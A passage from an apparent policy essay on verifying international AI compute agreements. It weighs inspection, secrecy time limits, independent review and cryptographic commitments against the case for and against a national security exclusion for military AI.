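**Disclosure only to a verification body.** Inspectors could examine the withheld chips through something like the chemical weapons treaty's managed access, then tell other governments whether B's figures added up. Only this safeguard fully answers the third question, though readers would have to trust the inspectors' conclusion.

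Harack and colleagues describe a way to limit what the inspectors learn. The two sides would jointly build and guard a neutral data centre, which would run agreed tests on one side's confidential records and release only the results, such as whether a training run stayed below a limit. They also suggest research into data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors could check and keep monitoring after the owner had moved them to a secret location. An army could then prove how many chips it had without revealing where they were.

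Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues warn that nobody has built or stress-tested many of the technologies they discuss. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for them, because inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. These inspections could start sooner, but B would have to admit foreign inspectors to some of its most sensitive buildings.

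**A time limit on secrecy.** B could keep the entries secret for three years and then publish them. Harack and colleagues list delay among the things states can negotiate, since later checks reveal less about current operations. A short limit might suit training runs, because a three-year-old model will usually be far behind the newest ones. It would suit data centre locations less well, since buildings don't move. In either case, readers would get the information too late to prevent anything. The main benefit would be that officials make decisions knowing others will later read about them.

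**Independent review.** A judge or national auditor with security clearance could decide whether each of B's omissions was necessary. This would cost little and might lead B to publish entries that officials had withheld out of habit. It would help B's citizens more than State A, which has no reason to trust an auditor that B appointed. A foreign reviewer would be more convincing, but B would have to share its secrets with that reviewer, as it would with an inspector.

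B could make a cryptographic commitment by writing down the withheld entries, sealing them and publishing a fingerprint of the contents. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that a hash function calculates from a document of any length. In practice, nobody can work out the document from the string or find a second document with the same string. When B later opened the entries, anyone could repeat the calculation and check whether B had changed them.

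B would have to add a long random number to the entry before sealing it. If the entry contained only a chip count, a rival could calculate the fingerprint of every number up to 10 million and see which one matched.

Philippe, Glaser and Felten, in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, worked out a detailed version for North Korea. The United States wanted a full list of its nuclear sites, but North Korea had reason to fear that the list would help an attacker choose targets. Their scheme divides the country into a grid of 151,200 points. North Korea would seal a statement of what was at each point, even where there was nothing, and combine all the statements into one fingerprint that a diplomat could carry on a piece of paper. It could later open one point for an inspection without revealing the others. The United States could also name the coordinates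 of a place it suspected, and North Korea would have to show whether it had declared a site there. If it had not, a special inspection would follow.

State B could commit to the number of chips at each location in the same way. The commitment would prove that B had not changed its declaration, but not that the declaration was true. B could commit to an entry of "no chips" for a building that contained 500,000, and only an inspection or good intelligence would expose the lie. A commitment also proves nothing if B never has to open it, so the agreement would need to give someone the right to choose entries and have them opened.

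Recent proposals have the same limit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) suggests recording fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a data centre, so its operator can later show that the traffic matches the declared work. The method does not cover undeclared data centres. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) proposes that a nuclear power could use sealed declarations even without a treaty, and let satellites confirm that randomly chosen missile silos were empty. AI is harder to verify this way because satellites can photograph a data centre but cannot show what its chips are doing.

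### The case for a security exclusion

Governments have serious reasons to refuse an agreement that does not let them keep military AI secret. Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work, and that a list of where an army keeps its chips could help an enemy plan an attack. They cite Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what the inspectors learned about his security services against him. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) found that most states were reluctant to declare their warheads, despite decades of experience with nuclear arms control.

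Current diplomacy supports this view. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries would hold talks by November 2026. Holding talks is a much smaller step than exchanging lists of military computers. Triolo told VOA that even the planned channel for reporting accidents would last only if both sides protected sensitive information.

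Under the coverage formula, an exclusion is also better if the largest powers would otherwise stay out. Without A and B, the invented agreement covers at most 25% of compute. If they join and each withholds 40%, it covers 70%. Even if they each withhold 90%, it covers about 33%, and they might accept other duties they would have refused as outsiders. On this argument, negotiators should accept an agreement with gaps and try to close them later.

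### The case against it

The missing 30% would contain the military and intelligence projects, and perhaps the best commercial models too. Scher and Thiergart plan for a future in which governments are involved in the major AI projects. If that happens, a government could put its leading developer under a defence contract and lawfully stop reporting its work. Reports under the agreement would then be accurate about other projects but omit the ones it was meant to control.

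Baker and colleagues argue more generally that a state that wants to cheat will choose the part of a verification system where it is least likely to be caught, so the whole system is roughly as strong as its weakest part. A broad security exclusion would be the weakest part, and using it would not count as cheating. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance and treats the search for covert projects as a separate task from monitoring declared ones. If the agreement exempted secret military projects, inspectors who found one might have no violation to report.

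Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and other methods can find most facilities with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them, but that a state making an effort could conceal one of that size, and possibly one of 100,000. An exclusion would also let a state legally omit such a facility from its reports.

A national security exclusion could also weaken the restraint the agreement was meant to make possible. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an agreement in which each state complies because it knows that the others will probably stop complying if it fails to prove its own compliance. If state B can lawfully conceal 2.4 million chips, state A cannot tell whether B is complying and has reason to keep a secret reserve of its own.

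Secrecy may not always persuade more states to join. Harack and colleagues point out that governments agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after solving the problem of verification, which took decades. A cautious government might refuse to limit its own AI projects under an agreement that let its rivals hide theirs.

### Where an exclusion could stop

Each argument is strongest against an extreme version of the other. Few governments would open all their military AI to rivals, but an agreement that excluded all of it would bring most of them little benefit. The actual disagreement is over whether the large powers would disclose the existence and amount of their classified compute if they could keep its use secret.

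An AI agreement might be able to copy these options, since the nuclear model agreement already requires states to report the quantity of any submarine fuel they take out of safeguards. But that rule is untested, and nuclear fuel changes hands much less often than computing time.

The technical evidence supports different rules for data centres and weapons. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with detailed rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. Even then, they expect only limited verification of AI inside weapons. An exclusion for the software in a drone or missile therefore seems unavoidable, but excluding whole data centres is much harder to justify, because developers train the largest models there and inspectors can count the chips.

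A reasonable clause would let a state withhold the purpose, model and location of a classified project, but require it to disclose that it had withheld them and to include the chips in its national total. In the 40-state example, governments would still see 100% of the chips even if A, B and C hid what 80% of them were used for. Governments would not know whether a hidden project broke the rules, so any agreement that limited military AI, rather than only requiring states to report it, would still need inspectors.

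A first agreement may have to be smaller than this. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said that the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most that US-China relations allow, according to VOA. The two governments could begin by privately exchanging their total numbers of chips. The public would learn nothing, but each side could compare the other's figure with chip sales and its own intelligence.
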